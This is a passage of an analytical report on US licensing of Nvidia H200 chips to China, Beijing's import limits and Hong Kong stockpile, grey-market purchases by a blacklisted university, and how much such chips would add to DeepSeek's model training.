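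The Information reported in November that Kessler had pressed his staff to speed up H200 approvals. A licence for tens of thousands of chips depends on checking the claims of overseas buyers, and that work tends to suffer when officials hurry. The speed doesn't prove carelessness, though, since Kessler might have been clearing a backlog of applications that other departments had finished reviewing.

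BIS disputed the claim that it had approved the sales with too little scrutiny. A spokesperson told CNBC that Congress had received information about both denials and approvals, and that several agencies took part in the decisions. The Commerce Department added that the January rule imposed significant extra security requirements on applicants. These replies described the procedure, but the critics had complained about how officials carried it out.

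Nvidia's spokesman John Rizzo said that the review had taken more than half a year and that the approvals were "subject to strict conditions and limited volumes". The review appears to have been slightly shorter than he said. The BIS summary recording the approvals is dated 11 May, about five months after Trump's announcement and less than five months after Nvidia applied to supply Tencent. He may have been counting later steps, such as the lab tests. His claim about limited volumes is better supported, at least compared with what Nvidia had requested. The company also said that its shipments were legal and that BIS had authorised them.

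### DeepSeek's place in the licensing

Neither the committee's announcement nor the press accounts of the records name DeepSeek as an approved or rejected buyer. There is no public evidence that anyone applied for a licence to sell H200s to DeepSeek, or that BIS refused one.

BIS had probably not approved a sale to DeepSeek by 11 May. Two days before Reuters reported the Chinese approval, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2026) had written to the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, about DeepSeek's alleged links to China's military. Mast's committee even mentioned that BYD could buy 4,000 chips, so it would almost certainly have announced a licence for DeepSeek if it had found one. But more than 600,000 of the approved chips were for buyers other than the four it singled out, so some doubt remains.

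The absence of reports about an application is much harder to interpret. It could mean that no seller applied, that an application was awaiting a decision in May, or that BIS rejected one without the committee or the press drawing attention to it. BIS approved roughly 2.6 million fewer chips than companies requested, but that gap doesn't show which explanation is right, because some of it came from BIS cutting the size of orders, as seems to have happened with Tencent, rather than turning buyers away.

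Digital Watch's *China gives DeepSeek conditional OK for Nvidia H200 chips* reports that in January Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had received no confirmation that China had cleared DeepSeek's purchase. Nvidia had applied to Washington for a licence to supply Tencent in December, before BIS published its rule, so it did not need to wait for Beijing's approval before applying.

The records also end in May. Chinese officials reportedly told DeepSeek in July that it would be able to buy some H200s, which would have given a seller a new reason to apply for a licence. The records the committee published would not include any application made after that.

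If a seller did apply, DeepSeek's alleged military links could be a serious obstacle. BIS would not have to accept the select committee's claims, but if it concluded that DeepSeek was a military user, the seller could not make the required certification and the application would revert to the presumption of denial.

DeepSeek could also have gained access to H200s through another company's licence. If Alibaba, for example, had planned to rent some of its chips to DeepSeek, Nvidia would have had to include DeepSeek in the list of remote users. By granting the licence, BIS would then have let DeepSeek use the chips without buying them. The public accounts of the records don't cover those lists.

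On 16 November, the Commerce Department issued an interim final rule to stop Chinese companies from leasing Nvidia computing power in data centres outside China, which earlier controls had not prohibited. BIS distanced itself from the rule, saying it was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the White House National Security Council.

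## How Beijing limited H200 imports after January

By 11 May BIS had licensed nearly 880,000 AI chips for sale to China, but Nvidia had earned nothing from H200s there. In its quarterly report to American regulators in August, Nvidia wrote that the US had licensed small amounts of H200s but that "such sales were restricted by the PRC government".

### Clearance without deliveries

In March the chips had seemed likely to arrive soon. On 17 March Jensen Huang told a press conference in San Jose that Nvidia had licences for "many customers in China" and purchase orders from many of them. CNBC reported the same day that, according to Huang, the US and Chinese governments had both given clearance. Nvidia was restarting production of the H200, which it had halted because of regulatory trouble in both countries.

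There was little evidence that Beijing had approved the purchases. One source told Reuters that China had issued licences for many customers. Another, at a Chinese company, did not know whether the government had given final approval, only that Nvidia was now accepting orders, according to the Reuters story carried by LexisNexis. China's embassy in Washington said it was "not aware of the specifics".

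Two months later Colette Kress, then Nvidia's chief financial officer, told investors that the company had not yet earned any revenue from H200 sales to China and that she didn't know whether Beijing would allow any imports, according to The Straits Times. Huang had said in January that purchase orders would show that Beijing had given permission, but after the orders came, the chips still did not enter China.

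The March clearance probably allowed companies to place orders without settling whether each order could enter the country, though Beijing may instead have changed its mind between March and May. The NDRC had to approve each purchase individually, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*, so a company could have general permission and still wait months for its chips.

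The delay led Nvidia to take a $0.4 billion charge in the first half of its financial year, which ended on 26 July. The charge covered H200s it didn't expect to sell and supplies it had already committed to buy. Huang told investors that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to zero.

### The July limits

On 8 July The Information reported, citing two unnamed people, that Chinese officials had told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they would get permission to buy some H200s. The total might be fewer than 200,000. In January Reuters had reported approvals for more than 400,000 chips for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent alone, so Beijing now seemed ready to allow in less than half as many.

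Officials also wanted to control how companies used the chips. The approvals were for training models, and Beijing wanted companies to use Chinese processors first for inference, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Companies had to explain in their requests why a Chinese chip would not meet their needs.

The South China Morning Post's own source said the government planned to let selected companies, including Alibaba, buy limited numbers of H200s. *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) reports this alongside The Information's account. The second source makes the policy change more believable but adds nothing about DeepSeek, because the newspaper relied on The Information for that name.

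Even the full 200,000 would have been modest by industry standards. The Straits Times reports that a single data centre can hold more than 400,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Based on the two chips' TPP figures, 200,000 H200s can do about as much computation as 56,000 B300s, or about a seventh as much as 400,000 B300s.

The Chinese government did not publish any of these limits. Liu Chang, an embassy spokesperson, neither confirmed nor denied the July report, but called for "mutual benefit" and objected to the "politicisation" of trade and technology.

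### What Beijing was trying to achieve

Chinese AI developers, like American ones, could not get enough computing power to train and run their models. Shi Shenchang, a Shanghai lawyer who works on export controls, told the South China Morning Post that Chinese chips were unlikely to fill the gap soon. Officials had to weigh this shortage against the government's long-standing goal of a domestic chip industry, because a Chinese company that buys an H200 has less reason to buy from Huawei.

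By admitting H200s for training only, Beijing could relieve the worst of the chip shortage while giving up relatively little of the demand that its own chipmakers could meet. Training a large model requires thousands of linked chips running for weeks and depends heavily on software, where Nvidia's lead is hardest to match. Inference can run on much smaller groups of chips, and because it grows with the number of users, it could give Chinese chipmakers a large and steady market.

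This would be difficult to enforce, because a company that has finished training a model on H200s could start serving users on the same machines the next day. Officials would have to inspect the data centres or trust the buyers. A cap on the number of chips is much easier to check, which may be one reason officials wanted both.

Whether the restrictions helped Chinese chipmakers depends on how much those companies could produce. If Huawei was already selling every chip it could make, keeping out another 100,000 H200s would have left developers with less compute without raising Huawei's sales in 2026. The benefit would come later, if chipmakers invested more because they were sure of having customers, and if developers spent the intervening years adapting their software to Chinese hardware. Analysts quoted by Feng take a similar view of the July plan, calling it a "middle-ground solution"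 that would temporarily ease the training bottleneck and give domestic chipmakers time to catch up.

Beijing also worried about depending on a supplier that Washington controls. It had good reason to worry, because Washington had blocked the H20 and then reversed itself in 2025. A developer that builds everything around Nvidia's chips and software is exposed to the next such decision. Huang argued for American sales on the grounds that they would keep Chinese customers reliant on US technology.

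Chinese officials said that American chips could pose a cybersecurity risk, as they had said about the H20, but there is no public evidence that they found a flaw in the H200. They probably didn't believe it contained a backdoor for American intelligence, since they let the country's largest internet companies install thousands of the chips. Their actions are consistent with a milder worry about sensitive data passing through American hardware. Inference processes users' questions and documents, so keeping American chips out of it would reduce that exposure.

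In October Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that complies with American export rules. At list price the cards would cost over $35 billion, more than twice the value of 600,000 H200s at $27,000 each. If Beijing lets them in, it can hardly be trying to end its companies' reliance on Nvidia in the near term. But the orders don't show that it will, since the H200 also had plenty of orders in March.

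### The August deliveries and Hong Kong

The first sizeable deliveries came in the summer. On 18 August the Financial Times, citing two people with knowledge of the matter, reported that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s in recent weeks, and that a few other technology companies might soon get similar shipments. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) cites the Financial Times as reporting that Beijing wanted each company to keep the rest of its American allowance of up to 100,000 chips outside the mainland, to help domestic chipmakers grow. Regulators had told the companies they could ship those chips to Hong Kong, according to the same report.

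American export law has treated Hong Kong as part of China since 2020, so Nvidia needs an export licence to send an H200 there. But Hong Kong has its own customs border with the mainland, so chips can be stored there without Chinese import approval. A company could therefore use its American licence to get its chips to Hong Kong, then wait for Beijing to let them into the mainland.

A Chinese company could in principle also install its H200s in Hong Kong. Its engineers could use them remotely from Beijing to train models, and mainland data centres would still have to use Chinese chips. But Hong Kong doesn't have enough electricity to run the H200s, according to Tom's Hardware. Nvidia rates the H200 at up to 700 watts, so the 90,000 chips that one company might have to leave outside the mainland would draw up to 63 megawatts, excluding cooling and the rest of the servers. At that rating, 600,000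 chips would draw 420 megawatts.

Regulators may have expected companies to find the power or move the chips to other countries. They may also have been content to leave the chips in storage. A stockpile just across the border doesn't compete with Huawei, and Beijing could let it in quickly if the shortage got worse or Washington threatened to cut off supplies. No source says that officials planned this.

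### 600,000 chips that don't fit the accounts

On 6 November Reuters reported, citing two people, that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to the mainland. Three people said China had let some chips in, and one of them said several major internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. Beijing had still not approved imports in large volumes.

The figures published during the year measure different things, and several count the same chips at different stages, so they can't be added together.

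| Date | What was counted | Number of chips | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 January | Approved by Beijing for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, on unsettled conditions | more than 400,000 | Reuters, in TRT World |
| 11 May | Licensed by Washington, including AMD's MI325X | 879,868 | House Foreign Affairs Committee |
| 8 July | Total that Beijing might approve | possibly under 200,000 | The Information, in The Straits Times |
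| 14 July | Shipped to the mainland and Hong Kong | a "very small quantity" | Jeffrey Kessler, in Quaggin |
| 18 August | Delivered to ByteDance and Tencent | about 20,000 | Financial Times, in Deccan Chronicle |
| 18 August | Held by Nvidia, mostly built for Chinese customers | about 500,000 | Financial Times, in Tom's Hardware |
| 25 October | Sold by Nvidia in the previous three months, at $27,000 each | about 89,000 | Calculated from revenue in AsiaOne |
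| 6 November | Stored in Hong Kong | about 600,000 | Reuters, in AsiaOne |
| 6 November | Delivered to several internet companies | about 10,000 each | Reuters, in AsiaOne |

At $27,000 each, 600,000 H200s would be worth $16.2 billion. Nvidia's reported sales are far lower. It had no H200 revenue from China by May. In the quarter to 26 July, it made less than $890 million from shipping Hopper chips to China, under 1% of its $89.0 billion in data-centre revenue. The next quarter brought the $2.4 billion that Kress announced. The total is at most $3.3 billion, or about 122,000 chips at $27,000 each.

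A different price can't explain the difference, because for $3.3 billion to cover 600,000 chips, Nvidia would have had to sell them at about $5,500 each, a fifth of the reported price. It also couldn't plausibly have sold the rest in the 12 days between the end of the quarter and the Reuters story, since that would have meant about $13 billion of sales.

If the 600,000 figure is right, Chinese customers had not bought most of the chips in a way that Nvidia could count as revenue. A company normally records a sale when the customer takes control of the goods. Chips that Nvidia had moved to Hong Kong but still owned would appear in its inventory, and the 500,000 H200s it reportedly held in August would make up most of the total.

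That explanation also has problems. In July Kessler told Congress that hardly any H200s had reached Hong Kong or the mainland, so nearly all of the stockpile would have had to arrive in under four months. To qualify under the January rule, the chips would also have had to go through the United States for testing, and Nvidia would have owed the 25% tariff on them. If customs officers valued the chips at $27,000 each, the tariff would have been about $4 billion. Nvidia said in its August filing that it had been unable to pass any of the tariff on to customers. It is hard to see why the company would have paid so much on chips it had no assurance of selling.

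The two people may instead have counted chips that were on order, or stock that Nvidia kept elsewhere and intended to send through Hong Kong. Some chips may also have been in Hong Kong outside the licensing system, and their sales would not appear in the revenue Kress gave. It isn't possible to choose between these explanations without knowing who the sources were. A large number of H200s were probably awaiting Beijing's approval, but the evidence doesn't show that Chinese companies had paid for 600,000 of them or that all of them were in Hong Kong.

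The delivery figures fit Nvidia's accounts much better. The 20,000 chips that had reached ByteDance and Tencent by August would have cost $540 million. If "several" companies means four or five, the mainland had received perhaps 40,000 to 50,000 licensed chips by early November, fewer than half of the 122,000 that Nvidia's revenue could account for. The rest could be the part of the Hong Kong stockpile that customers had bought.

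### Prices on the unofficial market

Chinese buyers who could not get chips through the official route turned to intermediaries. Three people told Reuters that small quantities of H200s had reached the mainland indirectly, but did not say how many.

By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than six million yuan (roughly $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, according to one person who spoke to Reuters. That is about $110,000 per chip, four times the price Reuters had reported for Nvidia's own sales. This overstates the mark-up somewhat, because a server also contains ordinary processors, memory and networking equipment. A similar server had cost about a third as much a year earlier. Rising memory prices in 2026 may explain some of the increase, but most of it probably came from strong demand and Beijing's limits on legal supply.

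Sellers were offering servers with Blackwell chips, which no one may legally sell to China, for more than 20 million yuan, a little over three times the price of an H200 server. Blackwell chips calculate up to three and a half times as fast, so buyers seem to have paid roughly in proportion to computing power, with little extra for the outright ban.

These were asking prices from a single source, and buyers may have paid less. A procurement record published on 21 October shows that Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an paid 874,700 yuan for two H200s for its management school, or about $65,000 a chip. Reuters found the record, and AsiaOne carried its account in *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026). The price may be less per chip than the price of an eight-chip server implies because the university bought only the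 processors.

The purchase attracted attention because the buyer, Northwestern Polytechnical, does research on military aircraft, missiles and satellites. It is one of the universities known as the Seven Sons of National Defence. The US Commerce Department put it on the Entity List, its trade blacklist, in 2001. The Entity List has more force than the Chinese military companies list, on which Tencent and Alibaba appear. Sellers need a licence to supply a listed organisation with controlled American technology. Since 2019 the department's policy has been to refuse licences for this university in most cases, and the January rule on the H200 did not change that.

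The university's supplier was Shaanxi Bosuan Network Technology, a company whose contact details Reuters could not find. The record doesn't show where the company got the chips. Some licensed shipments had arrived by October, so the chips could have come from one of those. But the known recipients were large internet companies that were short of compute and had little reason to sell two chips to a management school, so an unlicensed source seems more likely.

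In January the university's cybersecurity school also signed two seven-month contracts, for about 441,000 yuan each, to rent access to eight-chip H200 servers. If each contract covered one server, the school paid about 11 yuan, or $1.60, per chip per hour. It wanted the machines for fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model to a particular task, and for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Washington granted Nvidia its first H200 licence in February, so these chips cannot have come from licensed sales to China. Either someone had brought them into the country without a licence or the Chinese suppliers were renting out machines abroad.

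Other contracts gave the university access to A100s and A800s, older Nvidia chips that are also subject to the controls. In April an institute paid 375,000 yuan for a service with at least 24 A100s to simulate structures and fluid flow, though the report is ambiguous about whether the institute belongs to this university or another. Reuters reviewed 26 procurement and corporate records from 2026 and found several more institutions with close links to defence research that had bought restricted Nvidia chips or rented access to them.

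Two H200s are too few to train a large model, and a management school may not have had a military use in mind. But the records are evidence of how easily an organisation on the American blacklist could find a supplier. They also show a weakness in Beijing's policy. Officials could cap what Alibaba imported through customs, but universities were buying the same chips from small domestic dealers and publishing records of the purchases.

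### Nvidia stops shipping

On 17 November Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping H200s to China, after its best quarter for those sales. It also left them out of its forecast, but that alone would not have shown that sales were ending. Its August forecast had also assumed no revenue from data-centre chips in China, and they then brought in $2.4 billion that quarter.

Kress gave no reason for the halt, but the events around it suggest two. The first is that Beijing's limits had made the business barely worthwhile. The $2.4 billion was 2.2% of the $107.6 billion Nvidia earned from data centres that quarter. Nvidia was paying the tariff itself, customers could not import most of what they had ordered, and buyers elsewhere wanted more chips than the company could supply.

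The other is political pressure in the United States. Huang had resigned the week before, while three Republican committee chairmen were seeking a briefing on his reported contacts with an alleged Chinese intelligence operative. On the day of the announcement, Nvidia created a board committee to oversee national security policy, export controls and trade risk (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026). Harvey Jones, the company's new chair, said that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace" (Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval*, 2026).

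The halt also came a day after the Commerce Department's new rule on leasing computing power. That rule dealt with data centres outside China rather than licensed sales to Chinese buyers, so it would not have forced Nvidia to stop. Most likely, Beijing had kept the trade so small that Nvidia lost little by giving it up, and the trouble in Washington determined when it did so. If Beijing's limits had been the only problem, Nvidia could have kept waiting for import approvals, as it had for most of the year.

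Despite the halt, a Chinese company that owned chips already in Hong Kong and had the right licence might be able to take them into the mainland once Beijing agreed. This did not apply to chips that Nvidia still owned, because Nvidia would have to deliver them.

Nvidia ended a trade that both governments had at least partly approved, with no public explanation and no date for resuming it. The episode was a useful example for officials in Beijing who worried about relying on American suppliers.

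### DeepSeek's share

The reports about deliveries do not name DeepSeek, although the reports about permission do. In January Reuters listed it among the approved companies, and in July The Information listed it among those that officials had spoken to. The Financial Times named only ByteDance and Tencent as recipients in August. In November Reuters wrote of "several major Chinese internet companies", which would fit Alibaba or Tencent better than an AI developer with a small staff. DeepSeek did not reply to Reuters' request for comment on that story.

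None of these reports gives a figure for DeepSeek. The July ceiling of about 200,000 chips covered all buyers, and officials had not decided how to divide it. DeepSeek had a strong claim to some of the chips, since it trains large models and Beijing wanted them used for training. But it would also have needed a seller with an American licence to supply it, and there is no public sign that anyone had one. DeepSeek probably received none of the licensed H200s that reached the mainland by mid-November, though it may have received a small batch that no one reported.

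## What DeepSeek trains on and what H200s would add

DeepSeek described in unusual detail how it trained V3 on H800s. It has disclosed much less about the hardware behind V4, released in April 2026, but it has disclosed enough about the model to estimate what H200s would be worth to the company.

### How DeepSeek trained V3

DeepSeek used 2.788 million chip-hours to train V3 on a cluster of 2,048 H800s, according to its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text, took 2.664 million of those chip-hours. The cluster processed V3's 14.8 trillion tokens of text in less than two months. DeepSeek used another 119,000 chip-hours to teach the model to handle longer documents, and only 5,000 for post-training, which turns the raw model into a useful assistant.

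DeepSeek put the cost at $5.576 million by assuming a rent of $2 per chip-hour. That figure excludes earlier research and experiments, salaries, and the much larger sum needed to buy 2,048 chips.

V3 still used little compute for a model of its ability. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares it with Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that performed about as well or worse. Meta used 30.84 million chip-hours, 11 times as many as DeepSeek, and its H100s exchange data faster than DeepSeek's H800s. The paper also mentions that some people doubt DeepSeek's numbers.

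### Making limited hardware go further

Most of the saving probably came from using only part of the model at a time. V3 has 671 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Most of its layers contain 256 small networks, called experts, plus one that handles every token. For each token, the model picks eight of the 256 in each of these layers, so it uses only 37 billion parameters, or 5.5% of the total. This design, called a mixture of experts, lets a model store more knowledge without a proportional increase in arithmetic. Llama 3.1 405B uses all of its parameters for every token, 11 times as many as V3 uses. Meta trained it on a similar amount of text, so that difference alone could explain the gap in chip-hours.

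DeepSeek also did most of the arithmetic with eight-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. In theory this doubles a chip's speed and halves the memory they take up, but it increases rounding errors. Eight bits can represent only a narrow range of values, so the software has to scale each group of numbers to fit, and scaling to fit one unusually large value shrinks the others towards zero. DeepSeek's engineers reduced this problem by scaling small groups separately, in some cases 128 values at a time.

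They then found that the H800 keeps only about 14 bits of precision when it adds up eight-bit products, which in one test caused errors of nearly 2%. They worked around this by moving the running total to a more precise part of the chip after every 128 products. In trials on two smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25% of the error with 16-bit arithmetic. DeepSeek attributes this limit in the H800 to the Hopper design, so the H200 presumably shares it.

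DeepSeek used a third method to work around the slow links. V3's experts sit on different chips, so each token's data has to travel to the chips that hold its experts and back. DeepSeek found that this took about as long as the calculations, so doing one after the other would have left the processors idle roughly half the time. Its engineers wrote a schedule called DualPipe, which splits the work into chunks and sends the data for one chunk while the chips calculate another. They also limited each token to experts on at most four servers, because data moved about three times faster inside a server than between servers.

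Overlapping the two hid the delay, but DeepSeek had to set aside 20 of each H800's 132 processing units (15%) to manage the traffic. It asked chipmakers to build separate hardware for the job.

Jin and colleagues find that Chinese research in general shifted after the 2022 controls towards methods that save compute, such as model compression and more efficient inference. Scarcity was surely one motive, but a mixture of experts saves money on any hardware, so DeepSeek would have had good reason to use one even with unlimited H100s. The workarounds for slow links between chips are easier to trace to the American rules.

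### V4 and its undisclosed hardware

DeepSeek released V4 on 24 April 2026 in two sizes. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them for each token, while V4-Flash has 284 billion and uses 13 billion. DeepSeek trained Pro on 33 trillion tokens and Flash on 32 trillion, more than twice as many as it used for V3.

Much of the new engineering described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's technical report, again aims to save compute and memory. Both models can process a million tokens at once. A model normally stores detailed data on all the text it has processed so far, which can fill a chip's memory, so V4 compresses that data. At a million tokens, Pro needs 27% of the computation per token that DeepSeek's previous model, V3.2, needed, and a tenth of the memory for stored data.

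The technical report describes the training settings in great detail but omits the type and number of chips, the hours and the cost. Fortune (2026) reported on launch day that DeepSeek said it had used Huawei's Ascend processors to train the model. That is probably wrong, or true of only part of the work. In the technical report, DeepSeek describes testing one technique, a finer-grained way of overlapping communication with calculation, on both Nvidia and Ascend chips. The reported speed gains are for running models rather than pre-training them, and the code DeepSeek released for the technique is for Nvidia chips.

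Other details in the report point to Nvidia. Some of V4's core software depends on features of Nvidia's processors, and DeepSeek designed that software to give identical results in training and inference. V4's training also relied on an eight-bit number format that Huawei first supported in its Ascend 950 chips, which came out in early 2026, too late for most of that training. The South China Morning Post reported around the launch that leading Chinese models still depended on advanced American chips for training. DeepSeek faces separate allegations in Washington that the Nvidia chips it used included banned Blackwells.

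In DeepSeek's own tests, V4-Pro came close to the best American models of the time. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, it scored 37.7%, against 44.4% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. On a common test of fixing software bugs, it scored 80.6%, against 80.8% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. DeepSeek estimated from the reasoning tests that it was three to six months behind. American companies have since released much stronger models, so the April scores now understate how far behind V4-Pro is.

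### How long H200s would take

A rule of thumb gives the amount of calculation in a training run:

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

For each token, the model uses every active parameter in one multiplication and one addition to make its prediction. Calculating how to correct the parameters takes about twice as much arithmetic, for a total of about six operations per active parameter. Training V3 therefore took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations (6 × 37 billion active parameters × 14.8 trillion tokens).

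An H200 can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second with 16-bit numbers. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so suppose a training run achieves 40% of that speed. One H200 would then need 2.3 million hours to train V3, and ten thousand would need just under ten days.

| Model | Active parameters | Tokens | Operations | H200 chip-hours | Days on 10,000 H200s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4-Flash | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 1.7 million | 7 |
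| V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.3 million | 10 |
| V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 6.7 million | 28 |
| Hypothetical larger model | 800 billion | 33 trillion | 1.6 × 10²⁶ | 110 million | 458 |

The hypothetical model has as many active parameters as DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly says today's largest models have. The estimates cover only pre-training, and they are slightly low because the rule leaves out the computation that relates each token to earlier ones.

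The same rule gives a check on DeepSeek's published hours. Pre-training V3 in 2.664 million chip-hours would require each H800 to average about 340 trillion operations a second. That is 35% of the chip's peak speed with 16-bit numbers and 17% with the 8-bit numbers DeepSeek mostly used. Neither rate is unusually high, so the published figure is believable.

The calculation would give the same result for H800s, because they have the same peak speed as H200s. An H200 trains faster only if its better memory and links reduce the time it spends waiting for data.

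### What better memory and links would change

DeepSeek says that communication need not slow a chip's calculations for V4-Pro if the chip has at least one gigabyte per second of link bandwidth for every 6.1 trillion operations per second. At full eight-bit speed, an H800 or H200 would need about 320 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's link speeds combine both directions, so the usable figure in each direction is 450 gigabytes per second for an H200 and 200 for an H800. The H200 therefore has more than enough bandwidth. The H800 has enough only up to about 60% of its full calculating speed, a level that training runs rarely reach.

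Those links connect the eight chips inside a server. A separate network connects the servers, and in V3's cluster it gave each chip 50 gigabytes per second. By the same rule, that is enough for about 300 trillion operations per second. H200s on the same network would face the same limit, so DeepSeek would gain less from the faster links than the specifications suggest, especially since it has already written software to work around slow ones.

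The extra memory is probably more useful. V4 stores the parameters of its experts as four-bit numbers, so V4-Pro takes up at least 800 gigabytes. A server with eight H800s has 640 gigabytes and can't hold it. One with eight H200s has 1,128 gigabytes, enough for the model and a fair amount of users' text. DeepSeek itself spreads its models over many servers (it ran V3 for users on groups of at least 320 chips), but there too, more memory lets each chip serve more people at once.

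To save memory while training V3, DeepSeek discarded some intermediate results and recalculated them when needed. With the H200's 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80, it could keep more of those results.

The H200 can store four-bit numbers but has to convert them to a longer format before calculating, so it does not get their full benefit. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that Nvidia added four-bit arithmetic with its Blackwell generation.

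### Why the final training run is only part of the demand

With 10,000 H200s, DeepSeek could repeat V4-Pro's pre-training about 13 times a year. It has no reason to do that, and a few thousand would be enough if it needed chips only for final training runs.

Developing a new design also requires experiments. For V4, DeepSeek changed how the model relates tokens to one another, how information passes between layers and how training updates the parameters. Engineers normally test each change on smaller models first, and many of the changes fail. Training V4 also became unstable at times, with sudden jumps in the error. Going back to an earlier saved version fixed this only temporarily, so the team developed two techniques to prevent it. DeepSeek has not published how much compute any of this took.

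Reinforcement learning has become another large use of DeepSeek's chips. For V4, DeepSeek trained more than ten specialist models this way, in subjects such as mathematics and programming, and then trained a single model to imitate them all. The models practised on simulated computers, and one DeepSeek cluster can run hundreds of thousands of these at once. By comparison, V3's post-training took only 5,000 chip-hours. DeepSeek's scheduling software can interrupt any job to make room for a more urgent one, which suggests that its chips are in heavy demand internally.

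During reinforcement learning, the chips spend much of their time generating the attempts that the model learns from, which is the same work as answering users (inference). DeepSeek found with V3 that memory access, rather than calculation, limited the speed of this work. The H200 reads its memory 43% faster than the H800, so it would help more with reinforcement learning than with pre-training. This also makes the distinction Beijing drew in July between training on H200s and inference on Chinese chips less clear, because reinforcement learning is a form of training that consists mostly of inference.

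DeepSeek also needs chips for inference, which continues for as long as people use a model, whereas pre-training is done once. It was short of inference capacity for V4 from the model's first day.

### What DeepSeek has said about its shortage

When DeepSeek launched V4, it charged up to 12 times as much for Pro as for Flash and blamed "constraints in high-end compute capacity", according to ARY News' *China's DeepSeek to make permanent 75% price cut*. It expected the price to fall sharply once Huawei shipped its Ascend 950 supernodes in large numbers later in the year. These systems link many chips closely enough to work almost as one. DeepSeek made a 75% price cut permanent in May, before the supernodes were due. Perhaps it had found more chips or decided to accept a lower margin.

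In 2024, Liang said that money had never been DeepSeek's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem", as quoted in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*. The company had raised no outside capital at the time, according to an interview with Liang translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*.

The most detailed account of the shortage comes from a leaked record of a nearly four-hour meeting between Liang and potential investors in May 2026. Zhang, in *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, reports these claims from the minutes:

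- DeepSeek had compute equivalent to about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips, most of it delivered in the previous two months.
- It was 12 to 18 months behind the leading American companies, with about a twentieth of their compute.
- It could not afford to train a model with 800 billion active parameters, even if it spent all its new funding on compute.

Feng (2026), in *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s surprising philosophy revealed in leak*, notes that DeepSeek has not confirmed that the record is genuine. But Fortune (2026) carried a Bloomberg report that DeepSeek had paused a later fundraising round, partly because Liang was frustrated by online reports of his comments. He would have had less reason to be frustrated if someone had invented the whole record, so it is probably genuine in outline, though individual figures could be wrong.

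The new hardware was probably not H200s bought under American licences, because those did not start to reach Chinese companies in quantity until the summer. "Equivalent" could mean Huawei chips, Nvidia chips from other sources or rented machines. "H-series" is also vague, since an H20 is about a seventh as fast as an H200. If most of the hardware arrived in March and April, DeepSeek developed V4 with the equivalent of fewer than 10,000 chips.

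The estimated gap of 12 to 18 months is much longer than the three to six months in the V4 report, which covers only reasoning tests, where DeepSeek does comparatively well. Liang was also asking investors for money to buy compute, which gave him a reason to stress how far behind the company was.

Liang's claim about the larger model is harder to accept. At $2 per chip-hour, the 110 million chip-hours in the table would cost $220 million, a small fraction of the roughly $7 billion that DeepSeek raised. He may have been including experiments, extra training data and the cost of serving such a large model, or he may have meant that DeepSeek couldn't get that many chips at any normal price. TechNews' *DeepSeek 創辦人梁文鋒放話華為一年就可擺脫輝達，美中差距只在算力* (2026) reports that he said DeepSeek's compute could support only models of around ten billion parameters. That makes sense only for active parameters, and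 even then V4-Pro has almost five times as many.

Elsewhere in the transcript, which the business newsletter The Lowdown published in translation, Liang says that exploratory research uses very few chips and mainly needs ideas. He also says that high-quality training data, which people have to label by hand, is limited by time rather than by money or chips, and that half of DeepSeek's core researchers were working on it. H200s would not speed up that work. But he saw no ceiling to what larger language models could achieve, so he evidently still expected more compute to be useful.

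### Training on Huawei's chips

DeepSeek's first reported attempt to train a large model on Huawei chips failed. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that Chinese authorities had encouraged the company to use Ascend chips for the successor to R1, but it could not complete a successful training run, even with Huawei engineers at its office. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept the Ascends for inference. People in the industry told the newspaper that Chinese chips were less stable and had slower connections and worse software.

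Inference tolerates chip failures better than pre-training does. If one chip fails while answering a question, the system can send the question to another. In pre-training, thousands of chips work on the same calculation for weeks, and one faulty chip can halt them all or corrupt the result without anyone noticing.

With V4, DeepSeek supported Huawei's chips from the start. The model ran on several generations of Ascend, and Huawei had tuned its own software for it, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek Drops Cheaper V4 AI as Huawei Jumps In*. The support was for inference, and DeepSeek still warned that the service would be slow until the new supernodes shipped in quantity.

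In June a team led by Huawei reported that it had post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model on about 1,000 Ascend 910C chips, adjusting all of the parameters, according to James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*. The government of Shenzhen, Huawei's home city, announced the result. Fitting such a large model onto the chips and keeping the run stable is an achievement. But post-training can take far less computing than pre-training (for V3 it took 0.2% of the chip-hours), and the team started from a model that DeepSeek had already built. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, reports that Chinese chipmakers were still struggling with training.

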